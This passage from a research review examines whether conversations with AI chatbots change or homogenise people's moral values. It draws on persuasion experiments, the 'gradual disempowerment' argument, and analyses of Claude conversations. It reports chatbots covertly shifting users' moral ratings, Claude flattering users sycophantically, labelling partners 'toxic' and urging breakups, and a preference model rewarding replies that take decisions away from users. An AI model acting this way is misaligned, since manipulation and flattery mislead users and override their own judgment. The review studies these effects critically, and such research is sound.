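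People can also reject part of an AI's description of them. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) asked people to check profiles that an AI had inferred of how they communicate. One participant decided the AI was right and they had underestimated how much they talk. Another accepted that they used charm but rejected the word "flirting". Ruth can't dispute her step count in this way. These profiles describe habits of speech more than values, but revising one line and rejecting another is close to what Nguyen means by reflective control.

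However, an AI's account of someone's values can convince them without being accurate. Yun and colleagues compared the AI's account with a standard values questionnaire that the participants had filled in. The two matched moderately, but the AI consistently overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Many of the commercial models audited by Zhang and colleagues leaned towards self-direction in their own answers, and Chen and colleagues found that models favoured growth, which includes autonomy, when choosing for strangers. The three studies used different methods and models, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a chatbot might tell a woman who cares deeply about her family's customs that she really wants independence. Someone unsure of their values might accept such a description and start to live by it. Yun and colleagues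 also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead them.

Personal advice may be harder to resist because it fits the person's situation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants who received advice tailored to their context reconsidered their rankings more often and moved closer to the AI's ranking. The researchers detected no change in how participants rated the AI. Lower ratings might have been a sign that participants had noticed the AI's influence and objected to it.

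This makes it harder to hope that people will notice when a value doesn't suit them. Nguyen relies on boredom and dread as warning signs, and Ruth's sore knee was a sign that 10,000 steps was the wrong target for her. A chatbot that adjusted its advice to her knee, her sister and her mood would remove most of these warnings. Often she wouldn't need them, because the advice would be good. But if the chatbot also gradually moved her towards values she would have rejected at the start, she would have few signs of it.

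### Competition and the cost of refusing

A person who ignores a chatbot's advice is at a disadvantage if others gain by following it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI takes over more of what people do, institutions need people less, and institutions that still leave decisions to humans may fall behind their competitors.

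AI advice carries no reward of its own, but competition could reward institutions for following it. Suppose the hospital's committee went back to arguing for a week over each hard case, while a rival hospital followed its AI system within an hour. The rival would free its beds sooner and charge less, so insurers would send it more patients. The first hospital might then have to shorten its meetings, even if every member thought longer discussions led to better decisions.

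This part of the argument explains deference better than changes in values. Many law school deans, under similar pressure, complied with the rankings but kept objecting to them. The committee's values would be more likely to change once its older members had retired and been replaced by people who had never sat through a long argument about a patient's wishes.

The scenario's main weakness is its assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for this assumption. The disruption could itself interrupt that progress. If patients died after committees approved recommendations that nobody had read, voters might demand limits while they still had the power to impose them. AI has advanced quickly enough in 2026 to make steady progress a reasonable guess for the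 next few years, but the scenario depends on it continuing through decades of upheaval.

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for regulation and international coordination, so it does not treat the outcome as inevitable. A law requiring every hospital to discuss hard cases in full would take away the rival's advantage. A similar law would be harder to apply to companies that compete across borders, because it would have to bind their foreign competitors too.

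## Experiments on whether AI conversations change people's values

Researchers test whether users come to share the values a chatbot favours by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing their moral judgments afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the groups is unlikely to reflect pre-existing differences.

In some experiments, researchers instructed the chatbot to take a side, which shows how much deliberate persuasion changes people's views. In others, they instructed it to stay neutral, which is closer to how most people get advice.

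### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build two chatbots, one that argued from deontology and one that argued from utilitarianism. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Utilitarianism judges acts by their total effect on people's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. These discussions totaled about 49 messages per person. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone once more.

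The scoring method comes from the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. Each dilemma describes a harmful act, and the participant says whether it is acceptable. In ten dilemmas the act brings a large benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten the benefit is small, and both theories reject the act. An invented pair might ask whether a doctor may give a patient an untested drug without consent, once to stop a deadly epidemic and once to stop a few colds. Someone who cares only about outcomes will answer the two questions differently, while someone who cares only about consent will say no to both. The method gives each person two scores:

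utilitarian score U = share of small-benefit acts rejected − share of large-benefit acts rejected

rule-based score D = share of large-benefit acts rejected / (1 − U)

Suppose a nurse rejects nine of the ten small-benefit acts and six of the ten large-benefit acts. The nurse's U is 0.3, and D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If the nurse later rejects only three of the large-benefit acts and still rejects nine of the small-benefit acts, U doubles to 0.6 but D falls only to 0.75. Two scores are more informative than a count of verdicts because people can start to care more about outcomes without caring much less about rules.

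People moved towards the theory their chatbot argued for. Right after the discussions, people who had the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rule-based views than people who had the utilitarian one (Cohen's d = 0.90), and the utilitarian group scored higher on utilitarian views (d = 0.98). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. At d = 0.90, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in rule-based scores had lost about two-fifths of its size, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. They did not measure it again.

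This experiment had no control group without AI. The chatbots' theories clearly mattered, since answering the same dilemmas again can't explain why the two groups moved apart. But it is unclear how far each chatbot moved people, because part of the change may have come from thinking about the dilemmas for longer.

Reusing the dilemmas also makes the lasting effect harder to interpret, because a person who remembered judging one act acceptable would get the same score as a person whose whole outlook had changed. New dilemmas in the last session would have distinguished these cases. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the role of memory, and they conclude that people had internalised the chatbot's arguments. The experiment also lost 34 of its 160 recruits before the end, and their scores might have changed differently.

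Lyu and colleagues did not test whether people's values converged, but their published standard deviations show no sign of it. Among people who talked with the utilitarian chatbot, the standard deviation of utilitarian scores rose from 0.78 to 0.95 after the discussions and to 1.05 two weeks later. In the other group, the standard deviation of rule-based scores hardly changed. Each chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction but probably moved some people much further than others. People who talked with the utilitarian chatbot also remained almost as concerned with rules as they had been at the start.

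### From moral dilemmas to policies

In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who talked with the rule-based chatbot had higher rule-based scores (d = 0.77), and people who talked with the utilitarian chatbot had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). The rule-based group also cared less about outcomes than the control group did (d = −0.75). This result is closer to narrowing, because the rule-based group gave more weight to rules and less to outcomes.

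Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, such as legal euthanasia and a ban on most private gun ownership, and rated each one. The conversations had been about the dilemmas, not politics. Lyu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect on one outcome comes from its effect on another. They estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, lowered agreement with abortion rights by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, with compulsory vaccination by 0.44 and with enforced quarantine by 0.22. The estimated effect on voting intentions was negative for all 11 policies. These included both abortion rights and the death penalty, so people had not simply moved to the left or the right.

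Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who care strongly about rules worry more about doing harm than about allowing it, and so prefer to leave the law unchanged. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot, perhaps because people who agree that outcomes matter can still disagree about what a policy would achieve.

The policy estimates are weaker evidence than the moral scores. The researchers randomised who talked to which chatbot but could not randomise how attached people were to rules. A cautious temperament might make someone both attached to rules and suspicious of new laws, which would inflate the estimate. Participants also rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so the effect might have faded before an election.

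### Five minutes of persuasion

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter conversations. In a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and another was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so, and for the other four it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

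When a participant had rated an act above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency. The average of these ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When the rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter view. Among the 26 people in that analysis, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Average ratings of acts that participants had not discussed barely changed.

The chatbot was therefore always pushing towards the middle of the scale, so convergence was part of the design. In the same 26 people, the gap between their ratings of the acts they had judged mild and the acts they had judged serious shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. A chatbot with this instruction could make a population's judgments more alike, but the result isn't evidence about whether ordinary chatbots, which don't have the instruction, would do the same.

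Pushing towards the middle also makes the effect hard to separate from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A participant who gives the teacher an 8 on an irritable morning will probably give a lower rating next time, whatever the chatbot says. Teng and colleagues' index of overall persuasion counts every move towards the middle as a success, but in their index for the undiscussed acts, rises and falls cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore inflate the persuasion score and leave the comparison score near zero.

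To deal with this problem, Teng and colleagues ran a further analysis that split the undiscussed acts into those with high and low first ratings. Neither set moved significantly during the session, while the ratings that the chatbot had targeted did, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell too. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted because the targeted ratings held steady in that period. But the high ratings of undiscussed acts were falling towards the targeted ones, so the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. Their claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks is therefore doubtful, although some of the effect may well have survived.

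The title's claim about moral values is also broader than the evidence. The experiment measured judgments of eight acts, which the researchers chose because people in a pilot study found them moderately wrong. Someone might come to think worse of the manager without caring more about fairness in general. Participants' views on punishment changed less, and the overall effect on those views had disappeared by the follow-up.

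### Whether the chatbot's reasons matter

A chatbot's influence resembles ordinary moral argument if people change their minds because it gives them good reasons, but it looks more like deference if they accept a bare verdict just as readily. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the reasons matter in a May 2023 experiment with 1,269 people. Participants considered whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice ChatGPT had written for or against pushing. Some saw its reasons and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and the rest that it came from an unnamed "moral advisor".

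| Stated source and form of the advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Advice had a very large effect, but its source and the reasons given for it made no statistically significant difference. Participants found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues infer that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and accept almost any advice to escape them. They also suspect that people judge advice to be plausible because they have already followed it.

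In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia answered 18 dilemmas, some alone and others after hearing answers from a supposed AI or from six actors posing as participants. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people consider right. Participants conformed much more to the AI when it gave a sentence or two of justification than when it gave only a verdict (d = 0.80). When the AI gave reasons, its influence did not differ detectably from that of the six actors.

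Participants who faced the actors often only pretended to agree. More than half of their spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with under 3% among participants who heard the AI's reasons. People may have felt no need to please a machine, so their agreement with it was sincere, at least at the time.

The two results may differ because Krügel and colleagues used a single hard dilemma, where a person might welcome any answer. Venerina and colleagues had their AI contradict common moral norms, and people may want reasons before they accept an unwelcome answer. If so, the hospital ethics committee might accept a recommendation without reasons when its members are divided, but need an argument when the recommendation shocks them all. The groups in the Russian experiment were small, with about 40 people each, and neither team checked whether the changes it found outlasted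 the session.

### Chatbots with instructions to stay neutral

Rahman and colleagues tried to reproduce the situation of most people who ask a chatbot for advice, in which the chatbot has not been instructed to persuade them. In the experiment, 150 people discussed a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and 50 others formed the control group. The researchers told each model to act as a "thinking partner" that helped the user reason but never recommended an action or argued for a value. Each conversation ended after five user messages or ten minutes, whichever came first.

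Every participant advised three strangers in turn, and used AI only for the second. Each stranger had to weigh personal interests against obligations to others. One had been offered a better job in another city, where their partner did not want to live. Another was an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third, aged 23, provided most of the care for a disabled sibling and had just signed a lease two hours away.

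After writing each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how similar they were to each one, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's scores, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated:

personal focus = average score for personal values − average score for social values

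Personal values include independence, pleasure, achievement and power, while social values include tradition, security and care for others. A score of zero means a person gives both kinds of values equal weight.

Before using AI, all the groups leaned towards social values. After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more in the three chatbot groups than in the control group (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the rise came from achievement and power. People's raw ratings for care for others hardly fell, so they had mostly just given more weight to personal success. By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

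The control group read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had compiled from the same three models' summaries of the dilemma. This comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading AI-written text, but it would miss any effect of the text itself. The conversations also took about 3.7 minutes longer than the reading at the median, so some of the shift may have come from extra time spent thinking about the dilemma. Another control group that discussed the dilemma with a person, or wrote notes for the same length of time, would have helped to test this.

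Three models from different companies moved people in the same direction, and several audits found that models lean that way themselves. Rahman and colleagues think this lean is the most plausible explanation. But people who borrowed more words and ideas from their chatbot did not shift further than others, so the mechanism remains unclear. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict their shift either.

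Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can influence people without taking a side. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that even a non-directive chatbot moved opinions in spoken conversations, by 0.37 points relative to a control group. According to Rahman and colleagues, a small experiment on defence spending, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), also shows that a neutral chatbot can move preferences. A chatbot that makes no recommendations still selects which considerations to mention and how long to spend on each.

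### Did the users' values become more alike?

Rahman and colleagues looked for convergence by measuring how far each person's set of value scores was from their group's average. Right after the conversations, this distance had shrunk slightly in the chatbot groups compared with the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest convergence. With 50 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change in spread only if the change was at least 0.33 points, roughly a quarter of the initial spread. The estimated reductions ranged from 0.07 to 0.28 points. The experiment probably would not have detected a chatbot making people 10% more alike in one sitting, an effect that would matter a great deal if it built up.

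By the third dilemma, the spread had shrunk in the groups that had used a chatbot and grown in the control group. Rahman and colleagues traced the difference to how strongly people ranked their values, and found no convergence in the order of the ranking. For example, if one person puts achievement far above tradition and another puts it only slightly above, both could move to putting it moderately above without changing the order. It is unclear why this convergence appeared only after the average shift had faded, and the finding should be replicated before anyone concludes much from it.

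The written advice gives some evidence about whether people weigh fewer considerations. Participants who had just talked with ChatGPT covered a narrower set of ideas in their advice than the control group did, though their advice was about as long. The differences for Claude and Gemini were in the same direction but were not statistically significant, and all three differences had disappeared by the next dilemma. Advice that covers fewer ideas may simply be clearer. It would indicate narrowing only if the writer would have wanted to include the missing ideas.

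### Writing and ideas

Evidence that AI makes people's work more alike is much stronger than evidence that it makes their values more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people who worked with AI produced a less diverse pool of ideas than people who worked alone (g = −0.86, on nearly the same scale as d). But that average comes from only six observations, which varied widely.

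Most of these studies measure diversity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then calculate how close the texts are. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined several datasets of product ideas and found the AI pools less diverse in all 32 comparisons. But part of that analysis compared 1,781 human responses with 1,710 that GPT-4 wrote by itself. That comparison shows that GPT-4's own responses resemble one another, but not that people's ideas become more alike when they use AI.

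How much AI reduces the diversity of what people produce depends heavily on how they use it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with varying amounts of AI help. The pool of metaphors became less diverse when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied them and the AI only polished the wording. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that earlier experiments exaggerated the loss of diversity because participants had little reason to do more than accept the first suggestion. When people could work with the AI freely, they moved away from its early suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

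*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) examined human answers that AI models rarely produce and found that they were not generally of low quality, so losing them matters more than losing bad ideas would. The same gaps appeared across 66 models, and people who worked with an AI did not fill them.

More uniform writing does not necessarily mean more uniform values, as with students who imitate the style an AI grader favours. Borrowing from a chatbot may not make writing more uniform either. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations with a chatbot, but their advice did not become detectably more alike, because each conversation had gone differently.

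Writing could still affect values indirectly, since people partly infer what they believe from what they have written. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence on language, perspectives and reasoning in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, and argue that models favour common patterns that users then absorb into their own thinking. Their evidence on language includes falling variety of style on Reddit and in scientific papers, but their case that users' perspectives are narrowing relies more on studies of what the models write. The best evidence linking writing to attitudes is an experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues. People who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate later reported views closer to that side, even when the researchers had warned them about the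 bias. The researchers had biased the assistant on purpose, so the experiment belongs with those in which the AI takes a side.

### When AI use widens what people consider

Earlier research found that stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than stories written without them. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested whether having the AI write from the standpoint of many different characters would vary its suggestions enough to prevent this. Writers who received one plot idea produced significantly more varied stories than people without AI, while those who received five did not differ significantly from them. The experiment was smaller than the one it responded to, so it is better evidence that the problem is avoidable than that AI increases variety.

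*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories as they passed through networks of people, AI systems or both. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety. The mixed networks began with about as much variety as the human-only ones, gained the most, and had the most by the final rounds. A single session with an AI might therefore overstate or understate the effect over many rounds.

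These results concern stories, and a person can invent a wider range of plots without weighing more considerations in a moral decision. The closest evidence about opinions comes from *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. When the chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% when it gave a balanced account and 33% when it supported their view. Constant disagreement might help people notice what they had overlooked, or it might wear them down. Counting changed opinions can't distinguish between the two, but researchers could do so by asking people to list everything that bears on the question before and after the conversation.

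### How long the effects last

Lyu and colleagues found clear effects after two weeks, and Teng and colleagues found some, but the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared within one further task. The obvious explanation is that the effects of one-sided arguments last longer than those of neutral discussion.

How the researchers tested for lasting effects may matter just as much. Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues both retested people on the cases they had discussed. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new descriptions to rate each time, so people could not rely on a remembered verdict. People may well keep a conclusion about one case for weeks while their general priorities return to normal within minutes. If so, the three experiments don't conflict, and only Rahman and colleagues tested whether a change in general priorities outlasted the conversation.

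Short exercises can change people's reported values for longer. A review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found small to medium effects. In one experiment, a 30-minute exercise openly designed to make people value helping others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The exercise did not involve a chatbot, but it shows that a change in values from a single session does not always fade immediately.

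Trials with repeated exposure better reflect the situation of someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening. The longest relevant trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), had people talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It reports that this changed their preferences about seeking emotional support from an AI or from a person. The trial did not measure moral values, but a month of use might affect values indirectly if people who get used to confiding in a chatbot hear less often from friends who disagree with them.

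### Limits of the experiments

Among the experiments on moral judgment, the longest exposure was a single session, in the work by Lyu and colleagues, so none of them can show whether effects build up with daily use.

Most participants came from paid online panels. They may attend closely to whatever is on the screen, and they have no personal stake in a runaway tram or a stranger's job offer. People with a dilemma of their own might resist a chatbot more because they know details that it doesn't, or rely on it more because they are upset. The Hong Kong experiment took place in a laboratory, but it had few participants, and they were young.

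Nearly all the experiments also measured only what people said they valued. The exception is the charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, where participants decided how to split £97 of real lottery winnings with a malaria charity, and advice did not change how much they gave. The experiment had 572 participants, more than any of the experiments on lasting change, so its result is a reason to doubt that shifts on a questionnaire carry over into costly decisions. But people may have fairly settled views about giving money away.

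The models have also changed. Krügel and colleagues used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, and they note that it later stopped taking sides on that dilemma. A newer model might be more persuasive or more careful not to persuade, so effect sizes measured with older models are a poor guide to current ones.

No experiment has lasted for years, and a good one would be hard to run. Researchers could give some hospital ethics committees an AI adviser and leave others without one, then compare the reasons both groups write down for new cases. Every year they could switch the system off for a month to see whether the committees went back to their old arguments. But committee members in the comparison group would probably use chatbots at home, which would hide part of any effect. Many members would also leave before the end, so the researchers would have to track individuals as well as committees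 to tell whether members had changed their minds or been replaced.

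## Evidence from real AI conversations

Unlike most of the experiments, records of real conversations include people asking about their own marriages, jobs and families. They also cover far more people than any laboratory could recruit. But they have no control group, and they contain only what users typed, which may be weak evidence of what those users came to value.

### Handing moral judgments to Claude

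Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They focused on the three harms that can make deference a problem: false beliefs, actions against a person's own values, and judgments that aren't true to those values. They call the last of these value judgment distortion. In their example, someone who cares about a forest is deciding whether to support a project that would clear it. After talking to an AI, they come to feel that economic needs should override environmental protection, although they have learned nothing new about the forest or the project.

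A transcript rarely shows what a person valued beforehand, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. They count a conversation as having this potential when the user hands moral judgments to the AI, because the AI's values could then replace the user's. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and so could override what the patient wants, though many doctors don't do so.

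Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests for computer code, leaving about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation by following written instructions and described what had happened in those it flagged. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups, not the conversations themselves. The table gives an example of each level from the instructions, with the rates that Anthropic published in its summary of the study.

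| Level | Example from the rating instructions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop answering someone after three dates, and the AI says it was | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Over eight messages about a sister's wedding, a user keeps asking whether they were selfish and should feel guilty | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | A user seeks verdicts on divorce, parenting, work, politics and money, and trusts the AI's judgment above their own | 1 in 2,100 |

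Moderate and severe cases together came to 7,883 conversations, or about 1 in 190. Severe cases of the other two kinds occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Even at Claude's low rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases of value judgment distortion potential daily.

These rates are rough. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations, the two agreed exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Only about 7% of the conversations that passed the first filter received a moderate or severe rating for value judgments, so even a modest tendency to rate too harshly could account for many of those ratings. In a separate test, the filter also erred in the other direction, throwing out about 12% of the conversations that the larger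 model would have rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three kinds.

### Which judgments people handed over

The study's figures by topic combine all three kinds of distortion. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential for distortion, at about 8%. Society and culture came next, along with healthcare and wellness, at about 5% each. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, but its rate was below 1%.

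When users left value judgments to AI, they most often asked it to judge someone they knew. Many also asked whether they had behaved well, or whether a relationship could work. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In another, it described betrayed spouses as "emotionally dead" and treated an affair as a way of being authentic. Nearly all of these users had asked for a judgment, and few disputed the one Claude gave.

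The ratings don't depend on whether Claude was right. Someone whose partner hits them may be well served by a chatbot that calls this abuse and says they deserve better, but the conversation could still count as one in which they handed over a moral judgment. The rates of deference therefore include deference to good advice.

They also miss reliance that builds up across conversations, which matters more for slow changes in values. The instructions call for rating each conversation separately and reserve the higher levels mostly for repeated requests. Someone who asked one moral question in a new chat every evening for a year would have each conversation rated mild at most, unless the stakes were very high. The hospital committee's ten years of deference would look much the same, as a long series of separate conversations. The study also cannot show how many people were involved, because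 it did not link conversations by the same user. The 7,883 flagged conversations might have come from nearly as many people or from a much smaller group of heavy users.

### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of harmful actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. They found no case in which a user's value judgments had clearly become distorted.

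Most of the regret was about messages that Claude had drafted and users had sent to partners, former partners or relatives. These users came back upset, and some felt that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. They had acted against their values, but their regret suggests that they still held those values, because they could tell that the messages didn't fit.

Finding no distorted value judgments is weak evidence that none occurred. The method can detect a case only if the user returns to the same conversation and complains, and the researchers had found no clear example on which to test this part of their classifier. A search for regret can find people who briefly acted out of character, but it will usually miss people whose values have changed completely, like the members of the hospital committee in its tenth year, because they may have nothing to complain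 about.

### The rise from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using about 564,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose between October 2024 and November 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a change in the models' behaviour should have appeared as soon as people began using them. Users also discussed more personal topics over the period, but this explains at most part of the increase, because the rate rose within those topics as well. People may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles, or more people in trouble may have started using one.

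Another possibility is that only the feedback changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to rate a conversation about broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. Two other trends in the data fit this explanation. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% to 84%, and the share of rated conversations about software fell.

Longer conversations could also have raised the rate, because they give users more chances to ask for a verdict. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found that the average number of user messages per conversation grew about 1.5 times on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but not in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. The rise is a good reason to keep measuring, but it has too many possible causes to establish that Claude's users were becoming more deferential.

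### Approval from users and from a preference model

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of the conversations they rated. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

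Some of this approval may be deserved, since a person who asks for a clear answer and gets a sensible one has reason to be pleased. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the question for them to answer. Still, user approval is a poor way to detect this kind of deference, which matters if developers train models on that approval.

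The researchers then tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses would discourage such replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited the AI to take over, for example by asking what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the reply that the preference model scored highest, first from small samples and then from larger ones. The share of selected replies that took over hardly rose or fell as the samples grew, whereas it would have fallen if the preference model had scored such replies lower.

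In one of the study's examples, a user with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes, and the preference model scored it 0.84. Another reply gives nearly the same advice but ends by asking what seems more doable, and it scored −0.14. If these scores work as in the Bradley–Terry model, they give the first reply about a 73% chance of being preferred over the second.

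Telling a hungry person to have lunch seems unlikely to threaten their values, yet the researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem. They also admit that their grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently depending on whether they included a phrase such as "you know best", so the test partly measures whether a reply sounds respectful of the user's autonomy. The test does show that this preference model gave Claude little incentive to hand decisions back to the user.

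### How often Claude mirrors its users

When users leave a judgment to a chatbot, its answer may reflect the values they already hold. If this is what mostly happens, chatbots could have a great deal of influence without making people more alike. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined about 308,000 Claude conversations from February 2025 that called for some interpretation and not just facts. Claude models listed the values that users stated and the values that Claude's replies seemed to express, and classified how Claude had responded to the users' values.

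Users expressed values in 64.3% of these conversations. Recalculated as shares of that group, the results were:

- Claude supported the user's values in about 66%.
- It acknowledged them neutrally in about 15%.
- It reframed them in about 10%, accepting the user's concern but suggesting another way to see it.
- It resisted them in about 8%.

Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or explicit material and expressed values such as "rule-breaking".

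The study counts mirroring only when both the user and Claude express the same value, such as when a user says that honesty matters and Claude's reply also stresses honesty. This happened in about 20% of supportive conversations, 15% of those in which Claude reframed the user's values, and 1% of those in which it strongly resisted them.

Mirroring would tend to preserve differences between people. Suppose one woman tells Claude that loyalty to her family comes first, and another says that her independence does. If Claude builds on what each has said, their values will stay as far apart as before. Even without converging, each woman might come to weigh fewer considerations, because she hears more about the value she already stresses and less about the others.

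The risk of convergence is greater when Claude reframes users' values. It did so disproportionately in conversations about mental health and relationships, where users spoke of honesty, self-improvement or physical attractiveness and Claude responded with values such as "emotional validation". Claude was also unusually likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" when users asked for relationship advice. If it suggested healthy boundaries to both women, it would nudge them towards the same idea. Sharma and colleagues also found the most potential for distortion in conversations about relationships. Claude may therefore repeat the same few values most often to the people readiest to accept them, though neither study measured whether users accepted them.

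Claude's values were also more concentrated than its users'. Its five most common values, led by helpfulness and professionalism, made up almost a quarter of all the values it expressed. The most common human value, authenticity, appeared in 3.8% of conversations. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers inferred Claude's values from its choices and counted users' values only when users stated them. Many of the values also have little to do with how to live. "Authenticity" came up most often when people were writing marketing material, fiction or job applications, so Claude may just have been following instructions about style when it mirrored that value.

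Excessive agreement from an AI keeps people's views apart in a less healthy way. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed too readily or flattered the user, in 9% of guidance conversations, rising to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. A husband and wife who each describe the same quarrel to Claude might therefore both be told they are right.

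Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, partly on invented relationship problems, and in a stress test it was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as the previous version. This probably makes it a better adviser. But when a model agrees less with its users, its advice depends more on its own view of what matters, which is the same for everyone who asks. Reducing sycophancy could therefore increase the pressure on users' values to converge.

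### Diversity in ChatGPT conversations

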